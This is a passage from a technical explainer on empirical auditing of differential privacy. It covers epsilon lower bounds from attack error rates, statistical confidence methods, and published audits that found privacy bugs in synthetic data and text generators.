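For "member" answers, the limit is the one that followed directly from the definition of differential privacy:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

The definition covers every set of releases, so it also covers those for which the attack answers "non-member". The attack gives that answer with probability 1 − FPR when the row is absent and 1 − TPR when it is present. Because the definition holds in both directions,

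$$1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1-\text{TPR})+\delta .$$

The limit on "member" answers keeps an attacker from becoming too sure that the patient was in the data, and the limit on "non-member" answers keeps her from becoming too sure that the patient was not.

Each attack is a point on a square plot with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Guessing lies on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, and a perfect attack sits in the top left corner. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit on "member" answers is a line from the bottom left corner with a slope of 2.7. The limit on "non-member" answers is a much flatter line that ends in the top right corner. The lines cross at an FPR of 0.27 and a TPR of 0.73, and no attack can lie above either line. Two mirror-image lines below the diagonal limit attacks that do worse than guessing, which an attacker could improve by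 reversing every answer.

The area between the lines is the *privacy region*. It shrinks to the diagonal as ε approaches 0 and fills the square as ε grows. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP exactly when every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets falls inside the region, according to a theorem that Annamalai and colleagues cite in their survey. A single attack outside it is enough to refute the claim. Solving the two inequalities for ε gives

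$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}},\ \ \ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}},\ \ 0\right\}.$$

Suppose an attack has an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 20%, and δ is 0. Its "member" answers imply that ε is at least ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4, or 1.39. Its "non-member" answers imply only that ε is at least ln(0.95/0.80), or 0.17, because the attack also gives that answer for most members. An attack with an FPR of 80% and a TPR of 95% would give the same bound of 1.39 from its "non-member" answers, which are rare but usually right.

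The generator that copies column frequencies without noise has no finite ε. In the rare-code example, the code appears only if the patient's row is in the data, so the FPR is 0 and the TPR is 0.63. Only a δ of at least 0.63 could satisfy the definition.

### How epsilon limits the advantage

With δ = 0, adding the two inequalities and writing A for the advantage, TPR − FPR, gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε(1 − A). Therefore

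$$A\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) credits this bound to Humphries and colleagues. When δ is positive, the numerator grows by 2δ. The bound holds even if the attacker chooses all the other records.

The older bound by Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, uses only the limit on "member" answers and allows an FPR as high as 1. But if an attack answers "member" for nearly every non-member, its TPR can be only slightly higher than its FPR.

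| ε | Highest possible advantage | Bound of Yeom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 53.6 |

At ε = 0.1 the older bound is about twice as high as it needs to be. Even the sharper bound guarantees little protection at ε = 4, since it allows an advantage of 0.96. That would mean guessing correctly 98% of the time when the record is equally likely to be in or out of the dataset.

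No better bound is possible without knowing more about the procedure. Suppose a program publishes only whether a certain patient is in the data, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the false one otherwise. The program satisfies ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1 the answer is true 73% of the time, and an attacker who believes it reaches an advantage of 0.46, the highest possible at that ε.

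An auditor could also invert the bound to infer ε from the advantage A alone, as ln((1 + A)/(1 − A)), but this discards information. An attack with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 20% has an advantage of 0.15, which by itself implies an ε of at least 0.30, while the two rates together imply at least 1.39. The same advantage is stronger evidence of a leak at a low FPR than when both rates are near 50%, which is a further reason to report rates at a low FPR.

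### Allowing for chance

So far the rates were exact, but an audit has to estimate them from counts. Suppose the hospital makes 1,000 releases with the patient's row and 1,000 without it, and the attack outputs "member" for 200 of the releases with the row and 50 of those without it. The observed rates are again 20% and 5%, but they may partly reflect chance. To get a defensible bound, the auditor replaces each rate with the least favourable value that is plausible given the counts.

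The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes directly from the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in a series of coin tosses). The upper limit on the FPR is the rate at which 50 or fewer false positives in 1,000 runs would happen with a probability of only 2.5%. That rate is 6.5%. The corresponding lower limit on the TPR is 17.6%. The empirical epsilon is therefore

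$$\ln\frac{0.1756}{0.0654}\approx 0.99 .$$

Each limit is wrong in at most 2.5% of audits, so at most 5% of audits have a wrong limit, and 0.99 is a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence. If the auditor repeated the audit many times, at most one bound in twenty would exceed the true ε. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, stress that this guarantee holds only if the auditor chose the attack's threshold without looking at these 2,000 runs, a condition that many published audits break.

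The number of runs matters a great deal. For an attack with the same observed rates, the bounds are as follows.

| Runs on each side | 95% lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1.39 |

Meeus and colleagues tested each target with 200 rounds, 100 on each side. With that few runs, an auditor could barely show that this generator leaks anything.

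Clopper–Pearson limits are conservative. Because counts are whole numbers, the limits usually hold more often than the stated 97.5%, so the resulting bound on epsilon is somewhat lower than it has to be. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues consider this a serious drawback when every run requires training a model.

### The largest epsilon an audit can show

Now suppose the attack makes no errors in 1,000 runs on each side. The observed FPR is 0, but a true rate of 0.37% would still produce a perfect record 2.5% of the time, because 0.9963^1000 is about 0.025. The same applies to missed members. The bound is therefore

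$$\ln\frac{1-0.0037}{0.0037}\approx 5.6,$$

and no attack can push it higher. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro call this the *maximum auditable epsilon*. For n error-free runs on each side, it is roughly ln(n/3.7), so each additional unit of ε takes 2.7 times as many runs. An auditor needs about 200 runs on each side to reach 4, and about 81,000 to reach 10.

The ceiling also depends on the confidence level the auditor chooses. With 1,000 runs on each side, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues calculate a ceiling of 5.8 at 90% confidence. The survey by Annamalai and colleagues mentions audits at 99.999% confidence for critical applications, which would lower the ceiling to 4.4 with the same number of runs.

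Generators with very different true values of ε can therefore produce an empirical ε of 5 or 6. The noiseless generator with the rare code has an infinite ε, but an audit with 1,000 runs with the record and 1,000 without it, 630 true positives and no false positives would give a lower bound of 5.1. An audit cannot detect a violation of a claimed ε that is above the highest lower bound its number of runs allows. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro tested each generator on 2,000 releases. They detected that an old version of PrivBayes added only half the necessary noise when its claimed ε was 1, but could not detect the same bug when its claimed ε was 10.

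### Auditing through Gaussian differential privacy

An auditor who knows the shape of the noise can learn much more from the same runs. Suppose the hospital publishes the number of patients with bills above $1 million after adding noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The published figure then follows a bell curve centred on 1 if the data include the patient's row and on 0 if they don't. The centres are 0.5 standard deviations apart.

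*Gaussian differential privacy* (GDP) uses this distance, written μ, as its privacy parameter. A procedure is μ-GDP if no attack can tell its releases apart better than the best possible test can tell apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres lie μ apart. Write Φ(x) for the share of such a curve that lies below x, counted from its centre. The best test satisfies

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}),$$

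so an auditor can insert the Clopper–Pearson limits here and obtain a lower bound on μ. She then converts it into ε for a chosen δ by solving

$$\delta=\Phi(a)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(a-\mu),\qquad\text{where } a=\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}.$$

For the attack with 200 true and 50 false positives, the limits of 17.6% and 6.5% lie 0.93 and 1.51 standard deviations below the centre. The lower bound on μ is the difference between these distances, 0.58, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The general formula gave an ε of 0.99 for the same attack, runs and confidence.

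The difference comes from rare releases. With Gaussian noise, the releases that determine ε lie far out in the tails. In this example they occur in roughly one run in 10,000, so an audit of 2,000 runs will probably contain none. An auditor who knows that the curve is a bell curve can infer its tails from its middle. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates what happens without this knowledge. For Gaussian noise with an ε of 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the general formula gives an empirical epsilon of 0.3 for the best attack that exists at an FPR of 23%, even after infinitely many runs. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the proven ε is too high.

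They also measured the effect on DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, using a dataset chosen to leak as much as possible. Coming close to the theoretical ε took 100 million observations with the general formula and 1,000 with the Gaussian one. The Gaussian formula also raises the largest ε that a given number of runs can show. At δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε of 10 corresponds to a μ of about 2, which 22 error-free runs on each side are enough to show. An auditor needs more runs in practice, because even the best attack on such a procedure is wrong 16% of the time.

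### When the Gaussian formula is invalid

The Gaussian formula is reliable only if the noise is Gaussian. Suppose the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to its count, so the count satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. An attacker who answers "member" whenever the published figure exceeds 0.5 has an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.70. The general formula gives a lower bound on ε of 0.83, which is consistent with the true value of 1. The Gaussian formula gives a μ of 1.03, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the program exceeds its privacy limit by a factor of about 4.5, and more runs would only make her more confident.

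The faulty step is converting μ to ε. A μ of 1.03 shows that the count is not μ-GDP for any smaller μ. But μ-GDP is equivalent to a set of (ε, δ) guarantees, one for every ε, and a violation shows only that at least one of them fails. The auditor learns nothing about the guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁵ unless the procedure's true curve is Gaussian everywhere.

For this reason, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro used the general formula for PrivBayes, which adds Laplace noise, and the Gaussian formula for MST and DPWGAN. The empirical epsilon of 3.10 for MST, mentioned earlier, therefore comes from the Gaussian formula and isn't directly comparable with a PrivBayes figure.

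Random batches cause a subtler problem. DP-SGD selects records at random for each step, so the target's influence is a mixture of two cases, one where the target is in the batch and one where it isn't. Nasr and colleagues found that a Gaussian curve then no longer describes the error rates an attacker can achieve. They suggest either calculating the procedure's actual curve numerically or forcing the canary into every batch. Forcing it in makes the Gaussian formula exact again but leaves the random selection untested.

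The generators MST and AIM add Gaussian noise to their counts, but they first use a different random mechanism to choose which combinations of columns to count. In the main audit of *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) restricted both generators to counts of single columns, so only the Gaussian step remained. At a theoretical ε of 1 and a δ of 0.01, the theory implied a μ of 0.45, and their attack reached about 0.43. The noise step therefore leaks nearly as much as the proof allows, but this audit does not test how the full generators choose their columns.

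### Bayesian intervals

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues reduce the number of runs in another way, without assuming any shape for the noise. The Clopper–Pearson method bounds each error rate separately, then combines the two least favourable values, which are unlikely to occur together. Their Bayesian analysis instead calculates how probable each *pair* of error rates is, given the counts.

A Bayesian audit starts from a weak prior, Beta(½, ½), for each error rate. If the attack gives k false positives in n runs without the target, the distribution of the FPR becomes Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). The runs with the target update the distribution of the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, in the same way. For any ε, the auditor can then add up the probability of all pairs of rates inside the privacy region. The smallest ε whose region holds 5% of the probability is the lower end of a 90% *credible interval*,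 and the smallest ε whose region holds 95% is the upper end.

Suppose an attack on 200 releases correctly identifies 65 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members. Setting limits on the two error rates separately gives a 90% interval for ε from 0.30 to 1.49. Analyzing the two rates jointly, with the same prior, narrows it to 0.52 to 1.27. In experiments with image and text classifiers, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues obtained intervals 34% to 40% narrower than with Clopper–Pearson limits. In a simulation of an attack that was right 60% of the time, they needed just over 500 runs to estimate ε to within 0.15, compared with about 1,500.

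Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro found that, with 2,000 test releases, credible intervals would raise the maximum auditable epsilon by only 0.51.

A credible interval describes what to believe about ε given the prior and the counts, but it does not guarantee that its lower end will exceed the true value in at most 5% of audits. Nasr and colleagues therefore consider it slightly unfair to compare credible intervals directly with Clopper–Pearson bounds, and Ganev and colleagues give the same warning about their own figure of 0.43, which is a Bayesian bound.

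The Bayesian credible interval is most misleading when there is no leak to find. The pairs of rates that are no better than guessing form a thin strip along the diagonal, and the Bayesian analysis gives that strip almost no probability. The lower end of the interval is therefore always above 0, even for a procedure that ignores the target's row. In one published result, an attack on an image classifier trained with a theoretical ε of 10 guessed "member" all 1,000 times, which reveals nothing about anybody. The credible interval ran from 0.098 to 5.9, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to infinity, which better describes an uninformative experiment. An auditor who wants to refute a privacy claim should use limits with guaranteed coverage and keep the Bayesian interval for describing how large a leak probably is.

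### What a lower bound can show

If the lower bound exceeds the claimed ε, the auditor has refuted the claim at the stated confidence level. The refutation doesn't show where in the procedure the fault is. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) criticises audits of finished outputs for this. A developer needs to know whether the error is in the data preparation, the amount of noise or something else. At 95% confidence, an auditor who tests a hundred correct programs can also wrongly reject up to five of them on average.

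Even a tight audit cannot confirm a claim, because it covers only the attacks and datasets that the auditor tried. If an audit gives a lower bound of 3.9 for a claimed ε of 4, the true ε cannot be much below 4, but another dataset might still yield 6. The upper end of an interval doesn't confirm a claim either. For the image classifier with a theoretical ε of 10, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues obtained an interval of 0.005 to 0.17 when they attacked randomly chosen images. The 0.17 limits only what this attack achieves on such images, so a stronger attacker or a more unusual image could exceed it.

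Every valid bound for one patient is also a lower bound for the procedure, since her row and the other records are one of the pairs that ε has to cover. The traditional game, in which the other records change in every round, also gives a lower bound, because both inequalities hold for each table separately and so still hold after averaging over tables. But the averaged bound can be much lower than the bound for a particular table. In the earlier example of two equally likely tables, where the patient is either the only one with her code or one of two, the averaged rates require an ε of only 1.0, although no finite ε is enough for the table where she is the only one.

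### Matching the adjacency rule

A lower bound on ε applies only to the adjacency rule used in the game. The linkability game tests ε under replacement, which can be up to twice the add/remove value. If a generator's stated ε is 1 under add/remove adjacency, its ε under replacement could be as high as 2, so a lower bound of 1.6 from the linkability game is compatible with the stated value. The same bound from a game that adds or removes the target would refute the claim.

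The opposite mismatch can be worse than a factor of two. A procedure that publishes the exact number of patients reveals nothing under replacement, because the number never changes, but under add/remove it shows whether someone is missing. An auditor who tested it by removing a row would refute an add/remove guarantee that its developer never made. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro avoided this mismatch by replacing a record when they tested PrivBayes, and adding or removing one when they tested MST and DPWGAN.

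### Per-instance differential privacy

Between the epsilon of a procedure and the result of one attack lies the *per-instance* ε mentioned earlier, which belongs to one fixed dataset and one fixed record. It covers every possible attack, as the theoretical ε does, but only one pair of datasets. With exact rates and the same δ,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{empirical}}\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{per-instance}}\ \le\ \varepsilon_{\text{theoretical}} .$$

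Suppose the hospital publishes the total of its bills. It counts at most $1 million per patient and adds Laplace noise with a scale of $1 million, so the theoretical ε is 1 under add/remove adjacency. A patient's per-instance ε is the amount her bill adds to the total, divided by the noise scale.

| Patient's bill | Per-instance ε | Per-instance ε if the program omits the $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
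| $5,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| $400,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $2 million | 1 | 2 |

No attack on the patient with the $5,000 bill can show an ε above 0.005, however many runs it uses. This limit protects her whether or not the program is correct. If the programmer forgot the cap, only an audit of a patient with a bill above $1 million could reveal the mistake.

For a total, a patient's per-instance ε depends only on their own bill. For most other procedures, it also depends on the other records, as with the rare diagnosis code, and can change when a single patient joins or leaves. The hospital therefore cannot promise a patient a per-instance ε before it has collected the data.

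## What have audits of differentially private synthetic data found?

Stadler and colleagues ran public implementations of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1 and attacked outlier patients, who can reveal a missing safeguard. At that ε, the bound of Yeom and colleagues implies a privacy gain above 0.89 for every patient, but two of the five Texas outliers had a gain below 0.1. The linkability game swaps one patient for another, but allowing for this would not explain so low a gain.

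### Ranges read from the private table

Both generators need metadata: the smallest and largest value of each numerical column and the list of possible categories. The privacy proofs assume that this information comes from outside the private data. The programmers instead had the code read it from the private table so that users wouldn't have to supply it.

Noise does not hide this leak, and can make it easier to see. Suppose a generator divides the charges column into 20 equal bins and adds Laplace noise to the number of patients in each. Without the patient with the $2 million bill, the largest bill is $400,000, so no bin extends above that. With her, the bins extend to $2 million, and 16 of them lie above $400,000. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 10, so about half of those 16 bins get a positive count, typically around ten patients each. The synthetic table then almost always contains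 dozens of bills above $400,000 when her row is in the data, and none when it isn't. A smaller ε would put even more synthetic patients in the empty bins.

Stadler and colleagues changed both programs to take the metadata as a separate input. For the Texas data, they took the categories from public documentation and the ranges from patients in a different year. Adult has no comparable documentation, so they used the dataset itself and coarsened the ranges to hide the outliers' exact values. Most outliers then had the gain the guarantee implies. A few still fell short, and the researchers could not tell whether the code had further faults or the metadata was still related to the private records. They also doubt that many data holders could use the same fix, because a hospital with unique data, for example, may have no second dataset to take the ranges from.

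Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, measured how much this step contributed to the attack's success. Their private table described 4,898 wines by 11 measurements, and the target was a wine with two values far above those of any other wine. One of these was 289, where the next highest was 146.5. They fitted PrivBayes and MST 200 times with the target and 200 times without it, and used the summary-statistics attack of Stadler and colleagues. When the code read the ranges from the data, the attack was nearly perfect. When the researchers supplied the ranges, or estimated them with a differentially private method, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one combination of settings.

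The private method counts how many values fall into intervals that double in width, adds noise to the counts, and takes the outermost intervals whose noisy count passes a threshold. An interval containing only one extreme value rarely passes. This method reduces accuracy, so the researchers recommend a trusted external codebook where one exists.

The attack also performed close to random guessing when they raised the generator's ε to 1,000 but still prepared the columns at ε = 1. They conclude that the attack mainly detects leaked ranges. An ε of 1,000 guarantees almost no privacy, so this result shows that the attack detects little, not that the generators are safe. The result covers only one target in one dataset.

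### Six implementations, 10,000 runs each

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro ran the largest audit of private generators so far. They chose three of the top five algorithms from a 2018 contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, and tested two implementations of each. For MST and DPWGAN, they tested the original contest code, which outside experts had reviewed, and later rewrites from the SmartNoise library (MST) and the Synthcity library (DPWGAN). The two versions of PrivBayes came from DataSynthesizer, an open-source library, and Hazy, a synthetic data company.

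For each experiment, they ran the generator 10,000 times. They trained the attack's classifier on 6,000 runs, used 2,000 to choose the threshold that gave the highest lower bound on ε, and counted errors on the remaining 2,000. This is practical with small tables. On a 32-core server, the 10,000 runs took 35 minutes for Hazy's PrivBayes and just over 14 hours for the contest version of MST.

The first experiments used ordinary private tables of 1,000 rows, drawn from Adult or San Francisco fire call records, at ε = 1 and ε = 4. The query-based attack detected violations of the guarantee in all 16 experiments on the four implementations that were not contest code. A score based on the distance to the nearest synthetic row detected only 7 of them. All four implementations read metadata from the private table. For the contest versions of MST and DPWGAN, the empirical epsilon was about 0.

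To test the noise itself, the auditors then built the tiny worst-case tables mentioned earlier, in which the target could not change any range or list of categories. They would have preferred an empty table, but every implementation failed on it. Such a failure is itself a privacy violation, since it reveals that nobody else is in the data. The auditors also fixed the structure of the generators, such as the Bayesian network in PrivBayes, so that it did not vary between runs.

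The worst dataset depended on the program. Repeating the target in a three-column table raised the black-box result from 1.38 to 2.64 for Hazy's PrivBayes but made almost no difference for DataSynthesizer's version. The results at a theoretical epsilon of 4 were as follows.

| Implementation | Empirical epsilon, attacker sees only the synthetic table | Empirical epsilon, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
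| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| PrivBayes, Hazy | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST, contest code | 0.00 | 2.06 |
| MST, SmartNoise | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN, contest code | 0.00 | 3.02 |

The strongest attacks on PrivBayes and MST used the fitted parameters, and the strongest attack on DPWGAN interfered with training. The paper's figures for some of these audits vary by up to 0.14 from one place to another, so small differences between the rows mean little. The table omits DPWGAN from Synthcity because its privacy guarantee failed on every worst-case dataset.

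For the contest version of DPWGAN, the strongest attack gave empirical epsilons of 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31 at theoretical epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 10. Relative to the theoretical values, the audit was therefore least tight at the strict settings that a hospital would most want to check.

### What the bugs did

| Fault | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata read from the private table | Both versions of PrivBayes, MST in SmartNoise, DPWGAN in Synthcity | Rare categories and extreme values show up in the output only if the target is in the data |
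| Other preprocessing | PrivBayes in DataSynthesizer | Empirical epsilon of 4.62 against a claimed 4 |
| Reused random seed | DPWGAN in Synthcity | The "random" noise is the same in every run, so it hides nothing |
| Early stopping | DPWGAN, contest code | The length of training depends on the exact number of records |
| Too little noise | An old version of DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes | The true ε is twice the claimed one |

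The auditors suspect that the preprocessing fault comes from steps the privacy proof does not cover, but they did not find its exact cause. A privacy researcher had already found the noise fault by reading the code. The white-box attack recovered the size of the noise fault, with empirical epsilons of 2.03 and 3.92 for claimed values of 1 and 2.

The leak through early stopping was a new finding that the contest's reviewers had missed. DPWGAN tracks its total privacy loss and stops training when the total reaches the limit. For ε below 0.7, the code calculates this total from the exact size of the private table, so one extra patient changes the number of training steps. With training batches of a single record, the black-box attack gave empirical epsilons of 35.8 and 34.9 for claimed values of 0.1 and 0.4. Those figures come from the Gaussian formula, which does not suit this kind of leak.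 They are close to the maximum that 2,000 test runs can show, so the attack was evidently almost never wrong. The general formula would have given a lower bound of about 5.6, which still refutes both claims.

The white-box attacks on DPWGAN missed this bug despite having more access. They examined the network that distinguishes real rows from generated ones, but the bug mostly affects the network that generates the rows. An auditor who tests only attacks with the most access can therefore miss a leak that a recipient of the table could exploit.

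The auditors reported five violations to the developers in February 2024. By May, two of the developers had replied. Hazy's library now warns users when it learns metadata from the data, but Synthcity's latest version still had both of its faults. DataSynthesizer still had the metadata leak that Stadler and colleagues had made public in 2022.

### A tight audit of MST and AIM

Earlier audits of MST had reported an empirical epsilon of 0 at strict settings, leaving a gap between measured and theoretical privacy loss. In 2026, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych closed most of this gap for the noise step. Their audit, described in the previous section, reached a μ of 0.43 against a theoretical 0.45. They used an even simpler worst-case pair of datasets. One contained ten identical records with a 0 in each of three columns, and the other contained the same records plus a target with a 1 in each column.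 Adding the target therefore changes three counts from 0 to 1.

Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych fitted 5,000 generators to each dataset, trained a classifier on 4,000 of the runs, chose the threshold on 2,000 and tested on 4,000. The attacker saw 50 synthetic rows and the noisy counts. They attribute the earlier lower bounds of 0 to how the threshold was chosen. The threshold with the highest estimated leak may be an extreme one, which produces so many false positives on fresh runs that the lower bound falls to 0. They instead picked the threshold with the largest advantage. Their result supersedes the zeros for MST at ε = 1, at least when the generator counts single columns and the attacker sees the counts.

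The audits also found that MST and AIM add more noise than the requested ε and δ require, because both programs use a cautious formula to convert these values into another privacy measure. For a requested ε of 1 at δ = 0.01, the resulting μ of 0.45 corresponds to a true ε of about 0.8. The measured μ of 0.43 corresponds to an ε of about 0.75. The attack accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.25 gap between the requested and measured ε, and the conversion accounts for the rest.

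### Testing the code between the noise steps

The "grey-box" method of Cebere and colleagues locates faults that an end-to-end audit can only detect, and its basic check needs just two runs. The method works because a private program should access the data only through a few steps that add noise.

1. The auditor runs the program on a dataset D and records the input and output of every noise step.
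2. She runs it again on D′, which differs in one record, but forces each noise step to return the output it gave in the first run.
3. Everything outside the noise steps should now be identical in the two runs. If the program takes a different branch, or a monitored setting changes, private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it.
4. The inputs to each noise step may differ, but by no more than the limit for which the program calibrated its noise.

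This check assumes that the noise steps work. If the auditor doubts one of them, she can run that step many times on its two recorded inputs, estimate its privacy loss, and combine the results into an ε for the whole program. This takes little compute because she doesn't have to refit the generator each time.

Cebere and colleagues applied the method to 12 open-source libraries, using small artificial tables, and report 13 violations. Several were in synthetic data generators.

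- Synthcity's PrivBayes makes a private choice and then looks up an exact, noiseless value for that choice to decide what to do next. With certain settings its formula for the noise also gives a scale of zero, so the program publishes the true counts.
- The dpmm library's versions of PrivBayes and AIM take each column's range from the private data unless the user supplies it, which is the fault that Stadler and colleagues had described four years earlier.
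- MOSTLY AI, a synthetic data engine, runs two noisy procedures on some numerical columns but charges for only one, so the true cost is 2ε when the report says ε.
- JAM, a method for combining public and private data, uses a score that one record can shift by 4, but the code allows for less. The original research code had the right value, and the error apparently crept in when developers moved it to another library.

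Other violations were in ordinary statistics and training code. SmartNoise's covariance function limits outliers in the data but then mistakenly computes the result from the original data. Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, uses the exact number of records under add/remove adjacency, where that number is private. The leak is small for large datasets. Another bug, in SmartNoise's SQL tool, makes the reported ε higher than necessary, which reduces accuracy but does not break the guarantee.

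The method found no bugs in the versions of MST and AIM in the Private-PGM and OpenDP libraries, in dpmm's MST or in Synthcity's AIM. This is better evidence about the complete generators than the tight audit, because the method also tests the step that chooses which columns to count. But a clean result covers only the pairs of datasets tried. The researchers also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so the programs they flagged may contain more.

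The two 2026 audits seem to disagree about dpmm. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych used it for their tight audit because they knew of no violations in it, while Cebere and colleagues had reported the range fault two months earlier. Both results can be right, because Ganev and colleagues must have set the ranges themselves. If the program had read the ranges from the data, the target's 1s would have widened them and the attack would have been almost perfect, which it was not. A hospital that leaves the range setting blank does not get the guarantee they tested.

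### Differentially private text

Running the generator 10,000 times takes too long when it is a language model. Sun and colleagues needed 27 to 30 hours on a graphics processor to produce 100 releases for one setting. Their audit used four collections of 604 to 5,102 documents each: hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation.

The auditors tested three private generators built on a model with about a billion parameters. The first fine-tunes the model with DP-SGD. The second, Aug-PE, prompts a model repeatedly and steers its output towards noisy statistics of the private texts. The third, EPSVec, summarises the difference between private and model-written texts in a single noisy vector, which it adds to the model's internal state as it writes. The auditors ran each generator at ε = 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and without noise, and scored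 the target documents in 32 ways, such as by shared phrases or similar meaning.

Fine-tuning without noise left atypical documents badly exposed. On three of the four collections, the best score reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and identified between 34% and 61% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. With DP-SGD noise, the best AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.65, a drop large and consistent enough to trust.

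The evidence that leakage persists under noise is weaker. The auditors chose the best of 32 scores on the same releases they used to report its AUC. With about 50 releases on each side, the AUC of an attack that guesses at random varies by around 0.05, so the best of 32 could reach 0.6 by luck. For the financial news, the best AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.65 as ε fell from 4 to 0.5, but a smaller ε means more noise, which should not increase the AUC.

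Sun and colleagues also report that a tenth of the documents accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, compared with 10% if leakage were evenly spread. But they measured each document's leakage as a difference between two noisy averages and counted only the positive differences. If no document leaked and the differences were bell-shaped noise, the top tenth would still account for about 44% of the positive total, so the 40% figure is not evidence that leakage is concentrated.

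There is better evidence that noise protects atypical documents less than ordinary ones. When both kinds were attacked against the same non-members, using the drug posts at ε = 4, the AUC was 0.13 higher for the atypical documents, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24. This is a single comparison, run because an earlier test had pointed the same way. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 7% of the atypical members and 3% of the random ones, a difference that may be due to chance.

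### What the recipient of a table can detect

The gap between 0.00 and 3.10 for SmartNoise's MST may exist because the synthetic rows reveal less than the noisy counts, or because the black-box attacks fail to detect what the rows reveal.

The synthetic rows might reveal less than the noisy counts used to generate them, because sampling adds more randomness. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients have diabetes, and the generator adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to that count. For someone who sees the noisy count, μ is 0.5, as in the earlier example with the same noise. Someone who receives 1,000 synthetic rows sees only how many of them have diabetes. Sampling alone gives that number a standard deviation of about 9.5, so μ is about 0.10. If the hospital publishes 100,000 rows, the sampling error shrinks to the equivalent of about one patient, and μ rises to 0.45. Sampling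 protects a patient with a rare diagnosis much less, because a count near zero varies little.

Some of the extra protection can remain no matter how many rows the data holder releases. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a linear generator, which multiplies random numbers by a table of parameters to which the data holder has added Gaussian noise. A recipient with unlimited rows can work out how the columns vary together, but many different parameter tables produce the same pattern, so she cannot tell which one the data holder used. The earlier *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) had guaranteed a benefit only when the data holder releases few rows.

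The benefit disappears as the parameters grow relative to the noise, and Pierquin and colleagues prove that no improvement holds for every possible dataset. They also audited neural generators trained with DP-SGD and measured leakage consistent with their theory. The theorem does not cover MST or PrivBayes, whose parameters are frequencies that a recipient can estimate directly from enough rows.

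There is also good evidence that the attacks are weak. The black-box result for Hazy's PrivBayes nearly doubled when the auditors changed only the dataset, so the lower figure had understated what the program could leak. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) presents a separate attack for each generator, based on how it adds noise and using the synthetic data rather than the fitted generator. For text, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* describes an attack that fine-tunes a second language model on the synthetic data and checks whether that model assigns the canaries unusually high probability. The attack detects faint traces spread over many documents and was considerably more sensitive than earlier ones, although the main experiments used models trained without differential privacy.

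The way auditors choose thresholds may also explain part of the zero for MST, but not all of it, since the white-box attack reached 3.10 with the same rule. The rest could come from real protection or a weak attack, and no published audit of MST distinguishes between them.

When an attack fails, a hospital can partly tell whether the noise stopped it or the attack was too weak by running the same black-box attack on its own generator with the noise turned off. PrivBayes without noise is an ordinary Bayesian network, and the query-based attack did well against such networks on the most exposed records. If that attack fails once the noise is on, the noise has blocked at least some leakage that the attack could otherwise detect. The summary-statistics attack on the wine data stayed near guessing even at ε = 1,000, so its failure at ε = 1 is not evidence that the noise worked.

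## How far can sampling error and bias move a per-record estimate?

Suppose the hospital attacks one patient's row in 64 runs of the privacy game, half with her row and half without it, and measures an AUC of 0.68. She may be moderately exposed, or the release may reveal nothing about her and the attack may have succeeded by chance. More runs reduce this sampling error, but they don't reduce bias from how the hospital chose the patient, the threshold or the datasets. Most of these biases make a patient look more exposed than she is.

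### Too few runs

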